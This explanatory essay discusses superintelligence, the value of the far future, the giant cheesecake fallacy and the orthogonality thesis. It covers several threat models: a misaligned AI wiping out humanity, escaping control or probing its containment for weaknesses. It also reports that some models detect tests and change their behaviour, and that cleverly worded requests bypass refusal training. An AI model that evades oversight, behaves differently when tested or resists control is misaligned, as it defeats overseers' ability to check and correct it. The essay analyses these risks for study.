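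One reader asked how anyone could know that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified by today's world. Perhaps he would be horrified because some things today are horrifying. Another replied that he would have two kinds of shock, one at things like nuclear weapons and the other at the end of old taboos. That seems right, but people have to tell the two kinds apart afterwards, with the values they have by then. Yudkowsky says that shock alone proves nothing, since the vast majority of possible changes would make the world worse. So the fact that a future is unfamiliar is no reason to think it good or bad.

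### Life when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what they would live for. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can reshape human nature. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, where people still face scarcity and illness but handle them better.

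People who no longer needed to work could still garden, exercise or bring up children, but AI could do almost anything better, including enriching a person's own life, as *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains. A robot might grow better roses and even be a better parent. Yudkowsky thought that people must either keep such machines out of human affairs or change their own emotions so they no longer mind being unnecessary. Bostrom takes the second possibility seriously. People who can adjust their own minds can remove the despair, though some would say this hides the loss instead of repairing it.

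Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some of the purposes Bostrom considers. People might honour the traditions of their elders or try to make the universe more interesting. They might also receive a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs them, personally, to do something, so a machine couldn't do it for them. Bostrom is also hopeful because lives with little meaning could still contain immense pleasure and much else of value.

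Chess gives his view some support. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but people still play because they enjoy the contest. Not every source of meaning works this way. A doctor who finds meaning in saving patients needs patients whom nobody else could save. Some people would lose something real in a world without disease, but their loss is a weak reason to let patients go on suffering.

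Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom never explores how nonhuman minds would fare, and calls it a fantasy that people would rule such a world with their biology and desires intact. If the complaint is fair, the worry about purpose may apply only to the first few generations, and their successors might find it as puzzling as people today find the concerns of chimpanzees.

### Does an amazing future need superintelligence?

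Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2022 essay that superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient. His colleague Rob Bensinger helped write it and devised most of a scale for grading outcomes. The scale compares ways of using all of the universe that humanity could reach before running into distant aliens.

| Grade | What it means |
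|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as using all those resources to run glorious civilisations of ordinary humans |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as using them to run lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
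| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

On this demanding scale, a "pretty good" future contains at least as much good as happy modern lives in numbers like those Bostrom estimates, yet it ranks two grades below the top. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) also considers how few futures may come close to the best.

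Soares applied the grades to four scenarios. In the best, people solve the problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In another, humans somehow never build one. In a third, aliens who have solved their own alignment problem arrive and take over. In the worst, humans build a superintelligence with the wrong aims. He ranks humans without superintelligence far below the best scenario and far above the worst. He thinks a random alien species could plausibly do drastically worse than unaided humans, though this is much harder to predict. He expects humanity's present approach to AI to turn out even worse than the alien takeover.

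His case that superintelligence is necessary depends heavily on aliens. If humans never built a superintelligence, he guesses a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would. That leaves a 20% chance that humans keep control, in which case he puts the chance of a "pretty good" or better future at about 82% or more. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of a good future under human control. He calls all such figures rough and unstable.

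Humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which is evidence for the aliens. An early appearance is what we would expect if intelligent life is common, because expanding civilisations would soon take most of the resources and new species could arise only near the beginning. If intelligent life is very rare, it could have appeared at any time when the chemistry allowed. Soares thinks humans evolved perhaps within a billion years of the first opportunity, which he counts as weak to moderate evidence for the crowded universe. It also suggests that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, since nearer ones would probably have arrived by now. That would leave most or all of the Virgo Supercluster free, as Bostrom's calculation requires.

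A single early species is weak support, though, and without the aliens, Soares's own odds imply that humans would probably do well without superintelligence. But he doubts that unaided human brains could work out what the best future is or bring it about. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that superintelligence is necessary for a near-best future than to the claim that it is necessary for a good one. He is also comparing superintelligence with never having it, so his argument gives no reason to build one soon.

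The other half of his thesis, "far from sufficient", does not depend on aliens. He expects that AI built with anything like the methods of 2022 would by default turn the reachable universe into a valueless wasteland, perhaps full of tiny molecular patterns that no conscious being enjoys. An AI that did this would have to be about as powerful as one that produced a strong utopia.

### Does value keep adding up?

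Bostrom's enormous figures are numbers of lives. They imply an equally enormous amount of good only if a happy life adds as much to a universe with 10²³ people as to a village. Many people doubt this. Once billions of people are flourishing, billions more may seem to add less than the first billions did.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in population adds one unit of value. Ten billion people are then worth 10 units, the biological supercluster is worth 23, and the simulated one is worth 38. The settled supercluster would be two to four times as good as one well-populated planet, rather than at least ten trillion times as good. If value has a ceiling, the difference could be even smaller. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers both bounded and unbounded views of value. Much of the disagreement about the far future is over which is right.

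Bostrom argues that the future's total value could be astronomical even if some goods level off. Diversity might level off, because there are only so many ways for people to differ, while happiness keeps adding up. Happiness alone would then make the total astronomical, even if it counted for only 1% of what matters. This argument depends on some important good growing without limit, so a person who thinks that everything levels off has no reason to accept it.

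The same doubt applies within a single life. The question in fun theory of whether people would run out of fun amounts to whether a millionth year of life can be worth as much as the fortieth. Yudkowsky answers that a growing mind finds new challenges, which gives some reason to think that value levels off later than people expect. On a view with a ceiling, better kinds of life might raise the total when more lives of the same kind could not, so how good future lives could be matters more than how many there could be.

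Discounting the future, as economists often do with money, is a more serious problem for Bostrom's conclusion than he allows. He writes that the conclusion is compatible with some discounting. But light takes around 100 million years to cross the supercluster, so most of the settlement would happen very far in the future. At a discount rate of only one part in a million per year, 10²³ people living 50 million years from now count for about as much as 20 people today. The conclusion therefore holds only if the discount rate is almost zero. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral purposes, with some reason, since a toothache hurts just as much if it happens later.

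### Do people who may never exist count?

Another objection is that nobody loses anything by not being born. On "person-affecting" views, people have duties to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to create extra happy people. Bostrom explains that this leaves out nearly everyone in the far future, because almost anything that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. Different choices therefore produce different people, so no particular person in the year one million is better off for the choice that produced the larger population.

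The good at stake is then far smaller than 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive at the time, or 240 billion years in total. He put this terrible loss in the same broad range as those from poverty, hunger and disease.

He tries to recover the larger figure by arguing that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the distant future. He thinks putting the chance below 1% would be overconfident, because people forecast technology so badly. A 1% chance of a billion years of experience averages out to ten million years, far more than 40. He concedes that more wealth does little for people who already have plenty, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers,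 which need not lose their value in the same way.

This argument is harder to apply to the future in *Letter from Utopia*. A person-affecting view counts the benefit only if the recipient is still the same person. The more a mind changes over a billion years, the less clear it is that anyone alive today would still be there to enjoy the result. The cures and longer lives in Amodei's forecast don't raise this problem, because they would go to people who already exist.

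Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. In their view, filling a vast future with new people would do little good and could do enormous harm, so they could accept every number in *Astronomical Waste* and be alarmed by them.

### When the numbers swamp everything else

Suppose a project has one chance in 10¹⁵ of securing those 10³⁰ lives. Its expected gain is 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the world's present population. Anyone who aims only to maximise expected lives should fund it before any hospital or famine relief. Bostrom accepts something close to this for standard utilitarians. He says their first four priorities should all be to reduce the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. Philosophers call it fanaticism when even a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweighs every ordinary concern.

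One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but the cut-off is hard to set, and many small risks can add up to a large one that nobody should ignore. Another is to hold that large totals of value do not override duties such as keeping promises and respecting rights. Bostrom allows that mixed views of this kind might or might not support his conclusion.

In practice, the biggest obstacle is ignorance. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10¹⁵ from one in 10²⁵, or be sure that a project with such a slight effect makes the good future more likely rather than less. Multiplying a guess like that by 10³⁰ produces a huge but uninformative number. The possible future is just as large and good as before, but its size can't settle what anyone should do. This problem is less serious when the chances are large. If building a superintelligence carried even a 1% risk of extinction, the danger to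 the eight billion people now alive would be reason enough for great care.

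## Why does being able to do something not mean doing it?

A superintelligence might be able to cure cancer or fill a supercluster with happy people. How likely it is to do so is a separate question that people often skip. Yudkowsky called this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy in his chapter on AI and global risk.

### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Yudkowsky gives an example of someone who predicts what a superintelligence will do without considering what it would want to do. This person argues that the size of the cheesecake you can make depends on your intelligence, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. He may be right about what a superintelligence could make, but his argument "leaps directly from capability to actuality".

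The mistake is obvious when the subject is cheesecake, but Yudkowsky thinks people often make the same mistake about more serious subjects. He gives three examples of such arguments and fills in their missing premises.

| What the AI could do | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm all human resistance and wipe out humanity | It would decide to do so | We should not build AI |
| Develop medical technologies that save millions of lives | It would decide to do so | We should build AI |
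| Do nearly every job better than people, including art and music | It would decide to do those jobs | People will have nothing to do, and will starve or watch television |

The first two arguments both start from the AI's great power but reach opposite conclusions. Each also needs a premise about the AI's motives. Anyone who finds only one of them convincing has probably assumed something about those motives without noticing.

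An argument with a missing premise can still have a true conclusion. In the third argument, for example, employers could supply much of the motive by directing their AI systems to do the work. In *Colin Allen on Yudkowsky’s “Friendly Artificial Intelligence”*, the philosopher Colin Allen reads the fallacy more broadly, as a charge against anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome. On that reading, Yudkowsky commits the fallacy too, because he later co-wrote a book predicting a dystopian outcome, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Yudkowsky's chapter objects to predictions made without considering motive. Someone who argues that an AI would have a particular motive has not committed the fallacy, even if they are wrong about the motive.

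The argument against building AI also works with the weaker premise that there is a substantial chance the AI would wipe out humanity. But this premise also needs evidence about motive, because the AI's ability to wipe out humanity is not enough to show that the chance is substantial.

Yudkowsky sees the same fallacy in the common objection to safety research that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any aim its makers gave it. The AI would be able to do this, but it would need a reason to. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. He takes more seriously the danger that an AI might change its aims by accident while trying to improve itself.

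He also admits that dividing a mind into ability and motive is "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". Natural selection produces wings and eyes without having a separate part that contains goals, and a trained AI model needn't have one either.

### AIs are not a single tribe

People who notice the missing premise tend to ask what AIs will want. LessWrong's wiki page *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, which gives another version of the argument, calls this question the natural next mistake. Asking it means treating all AIs as "a single tribe, an ethnic stereotype", when the term "AI" covers an enormous range of possible minds.

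Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to explain why humans are alike. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would rarely act on the complete organ. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species already shares most of its parts. People differ in height and temperament, but they have the same basic brain. Nothing similar forces two AI designs to resemble each other.

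The idea of a space of possible minds goes back at least to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) begins with that paper, then treats every mind as a piece of software, which makes the number of possible minds infinite. Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There could be about two to the trillionth power of them, a number with around 300 billion digits. Each one is a possible counterexample to a claim about all minds, and a possible example for a claim that at least one mind does something. Yudkowsky compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

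Some generalisations about possible minds can hold even though there are so many of them. Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and that result covers infinitely many programs. Some aims might also be common because they are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. But each such claim needs an argument that doesn't rely on imagining what you would do in the machine's place.

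Yudkowsky had pointed out that the molecular machine ATP synthase is essentially the same in animals and plants, and that two AIs might differ more than a person does from a petunia. Phil Goetz, a reader of the post, accepted that the space of possible minds was very large but replied that ATP synthase is only a building block. Every English document contains the word "the", he argued, but this does not make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. A bigger difficulty is that engineers build only a tiny fraction of the possible minds. Today's leading models learn from much of the same human writing by similar methods, so they may resemble one another far more than two random designs would. That could justify some claims about today's models, but not about every superintelligence that people might build.

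People also imagine human minds in machines without meaning to. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 study in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. In their answers and retellings, participants still treated Uncomp much like a person, who can be in only one place and do only one thing at a time. Other participants did this even more with God, though they firmly believed God had no such limits.

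Some biologists made a similar mistake about evolution when they expected natural selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding, as a considerate person might. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) recounts that when researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals ate one another's young, especially female young. Cannibalism also keeps a population small, but the biologists hadn't thought of it because they would never have chosen it themselves.

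### Vouching for one system, as engineers do for a bridge

Yudkowsky proposes building one particular system that people have sound reasons to expect will behave well, rather than trying to predict what AIs in general will do. This may be possible even if the general prediction is not. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program does something as simple as multiplication, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand.

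Yudkowsky compares building a friendly AI with building a bridge. To promise that a bridge will carry vehicles of up to 30 tons, engineers choose a design they can analyse and add a safety margin. They don't need a theory of every possible structure, or to know exactly what load would break the bridge, as long as they know that 30 tons would not. Alchemists, by contrast, expected a series of chemicals to turn lead into gold but couldn't explain why it wouldn't do the reverse. Yudkowsky thinks people can survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI if they recognise their ignorance, but he fears researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded.

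*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work of developing trustworthy systems into the same steps the bridge builder follows: defining a system's purpose, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Each step is harder for an AI than for a bridge.

Nobody has specified "benefits humanity" as clearly as "carries 30 tons". Yudkowsky hoped that mathematical proof might help, since engineers already used it to check chips with 155 million transistors. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs in large numbers, so the work of proving things is less of an obstacle than it was in 2006. But a proof can show only that a system meets its specification, and the specification might be wrong.

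Companies also build today's AI systems differently, by training them instead of designing each part. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 about AI built by piling up methods that work, without anyone deeply understanding the whole. Amodei has admitted that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models, which suggests that this is roughly what happened.

A bridge carries a test lorry the same way it would carry any other, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some AI models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Engineers can also set a safety margin for a bridge because traffic does not search for its weakest part, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong aims might look for weaknesses in whatever was holding it back. The comparison with bridges is therefore better as a standard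 to meet than as a description of what engineers can now do with AI.

### What it means to be able to do something

Philosophers have long tried to define ability, and their usual starting point supports Yudkowsky's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the best-known theory is the conditional analysis:

someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried

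In the eighteenth century, David Hume suggested something like the idea that intelligence does not determine goals. The giant cheesecake fallacy is to assume that a system will do something because it can. If Hume's idea is right, this is an error of logic, because a system that would succeed if it tried may never try.

The definition of ability as succeeding if you try has well-known counterexamples, several with close parallels in AI. It implies that a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was unable to make it, but she surely had the ability. One answer is Jaster's "success view" (2020), which counts people as able if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. For the same reason, a single success or failure is weak evidence of what an AI can do.

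Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample shows the opposite problem. He imagined being offered a bowl of small red sweets when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The conditional analysis counts him as able to take one, because he would if he chose to. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so in the ordinary sense he is "utterly unable" to touch one.

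In other cases, circumstances prevent someone from using an ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she has no opportunity. Similarly, a crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone struck it.

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning in 2024. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a certain phrasing of the question, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. Being directed at the task replaces trying, so a model can have abilities whether or not it has a will.

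Harding and Sharadin also propose a way to test whether a model's output is directed at a given task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when you replace 23 with 24, but not when you replace the plus sign with the word "plus". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will get the original sum right but fail the first check. An evaluator discards outputs like that one and counts how often the model succeeds in the rest. Two different processes can produce the same outputs in every condition, so Harding and Sharadin think that researchers may also have to look inside the model.

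Companies usually train models to refuse harmful requests by having people compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind they prefer. Afterwards, the model is much less likely to attempt hate speech, for example, but when it does, it succeeds about as well as before. The training changes how the model uses its ability and leaves the ability mostly intact. Cleverly worded requests can get around the training, and a little further training can undo it.

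If the training worked so well that no request could get the model to try, the model would be like Lehrer with the sweets. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that most people would then say the ability had gone. They can handle the case by requiring that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the model. A filter that blocked every harmful output would work more like the styrofoam around the glass, since the model would keep its ability but could not exercise it while the filter was on. This difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

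In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) apply parts of this account to AI testing, advising evaluators to state exactly which system they tested and under what background conditions.

### Multiplying along the chain

A system uses an ability only if it has the ability, the opportunity and a motive strong enough to outweigh its other aims. The chance that all three are present is a product:

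chance of use = chance of ability × chance of opportunity, given ability × chance of motive, given ability and opportunity

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a future superintelligence could find a cure for a disease if it tried. If it could, suppose there is an 80% chance that it would have the laboratories, data and permission it needed. If it had all of those, suppose there is a 5% chance that it would want to find the cure. The chance that it would cure the disease is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that a low chance at any one step makes the overall chance low.

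| Ability | Opportunity | Motive | Chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 72% |

If the system were certain to have the ability and the opportunity, the chance would rise only from 3.6% to 5%. Raising the figure for motive alone from 0.05 to 0.95 would raise the chance to 68%. The last row shows the forecast of someone who commits the giant cheesecake fallacy, because leaving motive out is the same as setting it to 1. If the true figure for motive is 0.05, that forecast is 20 times too high.

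The more capable a system is, the more its motive matters. A superintelligence would almost certainly have the ability to do many tasks, and it could create some of its own opportunities by earning money or persuading people to help. Whether it did a task would then depend almost entirely on its motive. This applies to killing people as well as curing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems have goals that conflict with people's intentions.

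The words "given ability" and "given opportunity" matter because the three links can affect one another. If 5% of capable systems would use a laboratory to make a weapon, but developers keep nine out of ten of that 5% out of laboratories, the chance that a given system makes a weapon is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.45%. Using the 80% opportunity figure for systems in general would give 3.6% again, eight times too high. If dangerous systems were unusually good at appearing trustworthy, using the general figure would make the estimate too low.

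Even if each system is unlikely to do something, the chance that at least one of many will do it can be large. If 20 companies each build a system with an independent 3.6% chance of doing it, the chance that at least one will is about 52%. That is good if the systems might find a cure, since one success might be enough, and bad if they might build a weapon. But the chances may not be independent, because companies use similar methods, and a million copies of one model would probably share the same motive.

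### Why an unknown motive is not a 50% chance

Someone who has no idea what a superintelligence would want may be tempted to put the chance of a good motive at 50%, because it either has one or doesn't. Multiplying that by the ability and opportunity figures above gives a 36% chance of a cure.

But the same reasoning applies to anything the system might want. It would give a 36% chance each that the system devotes itself mainly to curing people, to wiping them out, or to making cheesecake. Only one of these can happen, but the chances add up to 108%. Dividing the possibilities into halves works only if there is some reason to divide them that way. Someone who lists four possible motives could claim 25% for each with just as much justification.

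Yudkowsky's chapter cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for confusing a person's state of knowledge with a property of the thing itself. If a system's motives are unknown because nobody has examined them, that is a fact about people's knowledge, not about the system. We can give a tossed coin a 50% chance of landing heads because we have long experience with coins, but we have no such experience to support a 50% estimate for an unexamined machine.

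The chance that a superintelligence will be helpful depends on how well its builders' methods work and what mistakes they are likely to make. Helpful minds take up a tiny part of the space of possible minds, but it would be just as wrong to conclude from this that the chance must be close to zero, because the builders will be trying to make a helpful mind, not picking one at random. An attempt that nearly succeeds might even be more dangerous than a random choice, if it produces a machine that cares about people in slightly the wrong way.

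Without any evidence about motive, the answer is a range. In the example it runs from 0 to 72%, which is too wide to be much use. People who have to decide may still need a single number, which for some might be 50%. But they should be able to give reasons for it, and should expect to change it a lot when they learn how the system was built or how it behaves in tests.

### Can a machine have a motive at all?

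Some people think it makes no sense to ask what a machine wants. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI "hellbent on destroying humanity" could do it, but he disputes whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The engineer Eric Drexler takes a similar position in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) and points out that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved.

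Soares answered this kind of objection in his 2022 essay by imagining a time machine. The machine performs a random series of actions, and if a chosen outcome doesn't occur, it resets time and tries another random series. It never plans, learns or feels anything, but people living through the final run would see one extraordinary coincidence after another, all leading to the chosen outcome.

Such a machine, connected to the panel of ten light switches described earlier, would eventually turn them all on without thinking. If it reset every future that was not full of paperclips, it would stop only at a future with machinery for making them in enormous numbers. That machinery would probably be well defended, because futures where someone destroyed it would contain fewer paperclips.

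The time machine's motive is just the condition that stops it from resetting. If someone changed that condition from paperclips to healthy patients and left everything else alone, the machine would be as powerful as before but would produce a very different future.

Yudkowsky had imagined a similar device, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets time after 99% of coin flips that land heads and 1% of those that land tails, the chance of ending up with tails rises from 50% to 99%. In the story, a man in a wheelchair uses the device to get his mother out of a burning building. It can't understand English, so he sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he ruled out explosions, she might fall from a window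 and break her neck instead.

The man wanted his mother alive and well, but he had specified only her distance. The story illustrates how much a person would have to specify to make such a wish safe. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that it is not about an AI and was never meant to show that a superintelligence could not understand what people want.

Nobody can build either device, so they can't show how any real AI behaves, but they do show that steering the world requires no feelings. *Learning to Want*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses "want" in this sense, for a system that reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when something gets in the way. People can investigate whether a particular AI does this by studying its behaviour, without settling whether it is conscious.

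Expecting a machine to behave mechanically can mislead people as much as expecting it to behave like a person. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the same resources, describes how the chess champion Garry Kasparov assumed that a computer's play would feel mechanical to him. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that he pictured a machine following rigid rules or blindly copying human moves. He wrongly inferred how the computer would play from the fact that it was a machine.

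The sceptics have a stronger case when they say many AI systems pursue only the tasks people give them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. It opens with one told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In his version, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It couldn't, so it went to a site where people hire others for odd jobs. Even if his account is accurate, GPT-4 didn't need a will of its own to do this, because the testers had given it the goal.

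If a superintelligence still worked towards nothing by itself, its motives would come from whoever gave it tasks. It would have no reason to wipe out humanity, but it would also have no reason to cure cancer until somebody asked it to.

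## Does greater intelligence bring better aims?

If intelligence brought good aims, the gap between what a superintelligence could do and what it would do would largely close. In the earlier example, a guaranteed good motive raised the chance of a cure from 3.6% to 72%. Making a system more capable would also make it better behaved, so people could stop worrying about its motives and concentrate on making it as intelligent as possible.

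In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) calls a version of this hope the "intelligence-completeness thesis". The thesis is that a truly intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers everyone affected and avoids losses it cannot undo, because these things affect its success at any goal. Chang grants that smarter systems do this better on average, but he rejects the thesis because an agent can do all of it without asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. For example, a poacher who plans ten years ahead may spare some elephants only so that he can shoot more later.

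### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Chang relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final aim. The skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence, such as planning, can serve any end. A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi.

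There are a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated aim, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be less intelligent might not stay that way for long.

The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing there is water on the table does not make you reach for it unless you also want a drink. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn everything about goodness and still have no desire to be good.

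Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or someone might build an intelligent system with nothing like human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be extremely good at getting what he wants either way.

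### Possible in principle, likely in practice

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist, not which ones people will build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular aim, including one that respects people.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend a modest claim about what is possible and then rely on a stronger claim about what is likely. It says this "switcheroo" exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair against anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as evidence that a superintelligence will have bad aims. Like the giant cheesecake fallacy, this inference moves from "could" to "will". The thesis only removes a reason for confidence that the aims will be good.

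People need to know something about how a system came to exist to judge which aims it is likely to have. Bostrom suggests looking at its design. Anyone who knows who the designers are and what they want can predict something about the system before it exists, but only if the designers can make it stably pursue the aim they choose. A more intelligent system would pursue that aim more resourcefully.

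Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence might inherit its motives from a person. If engineers copied a particular person's brain into a computer in fine detail, the copy might have that person's motives and keep some of them even after the engineers made it superintelligent. People who knew the original would then have some idea what to expect. Bostrom urges caution, because the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt the motives.

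### Would a superintelligence reconsider its aims?

People sometimes give up aims they come to see as foolish, and a superintelligence might do the same. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that those who fear superintelligence overlook this because they use "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal. But a machine that only finds good chess moves is not a threat, because to escape human control it would have to notice things that matter outside the game, such as its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon think a mind flexible enough to do this could also ask whether its goal was any good. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence supports their case, since it includes general wisdom.

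Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Those who fear superintelligence can easily imagine the program working out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they do not imagine it concluding that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

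The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that the program could consider any thought a person can, but argues that it need not accept every thought it considers. A more intelligent mind can still consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. Suppose the program considers whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games, the answer is no. If it means causing more suffering, the program can agree that it would be bad and do it anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

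Häggström argues that a mind would also judge any new aim by its present one, as Yudkowsky does when he refuses the murder pill. If an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever aim led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep the one it had.

He allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopted the aim of protecting ecosystems, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would change its aim because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence. Bostrom mentions a gentler case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final aim so that others will trust it.

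Because of such cases, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any intelligence and aim can go together in any environment, from a weak version, in which they need only be able to do so in some environment. Threats and bargains count against the strong version, but the weak version is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee good aims.

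Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their aims, even ones they grew up with. But people can do this because they have many aims and can judge one by the others. Someone raised to count sand might stop because the work was lonely. A machine with a single aim would have no other aim to judge it by, while one with many aims might well revise some of them. Whether those revisions were improvements would depend on its other aims.

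### Would it discover moral truth?

Häggström's reply assumes that one aim is better than another only by some agent's standard. If there are moral truths that hold for everyone, a superintelligence might discover that killing people is wrong, much as it might discover a theorem, and then stop wanting to do it. Häggström concedes that this would defeat most of his argument. But he points out that three claims would all have to be true:

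- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are (his version of moral cognitivism).
- Any such agent that learns them must act on them (his version of moral internalism).

Philosophers disagree about all three views. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll with 1,785 respondents, 62% accept or lean towards moral realism and 69% accept or lean towards cognitivism. Respondents split almost evenly on internalism, with 41% for it and 39% for its rival, externalism. So at most about 41% accept or lean towards all three.

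The true figure for what Häggström requires is probably lower. Cognitivism usually means only that moral judgements can be true or false, so someone can accept it without believing that intelligence is enough to find out which are true. Internalism usually means that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh. A poll can't establish who is right, but it does show how uncertain these assumptions are as a basis for deciding to build a superintelligence.

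Bostrom also replies that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. This argument is more convincing for a machine that is merely very powerful than for one that is also wiser than people.

A machine that did follow moral truth might not do what people hoped. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which morality requires maximising pleasure. The machine would then have a moral reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from optimal for this, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave people the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate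 it.

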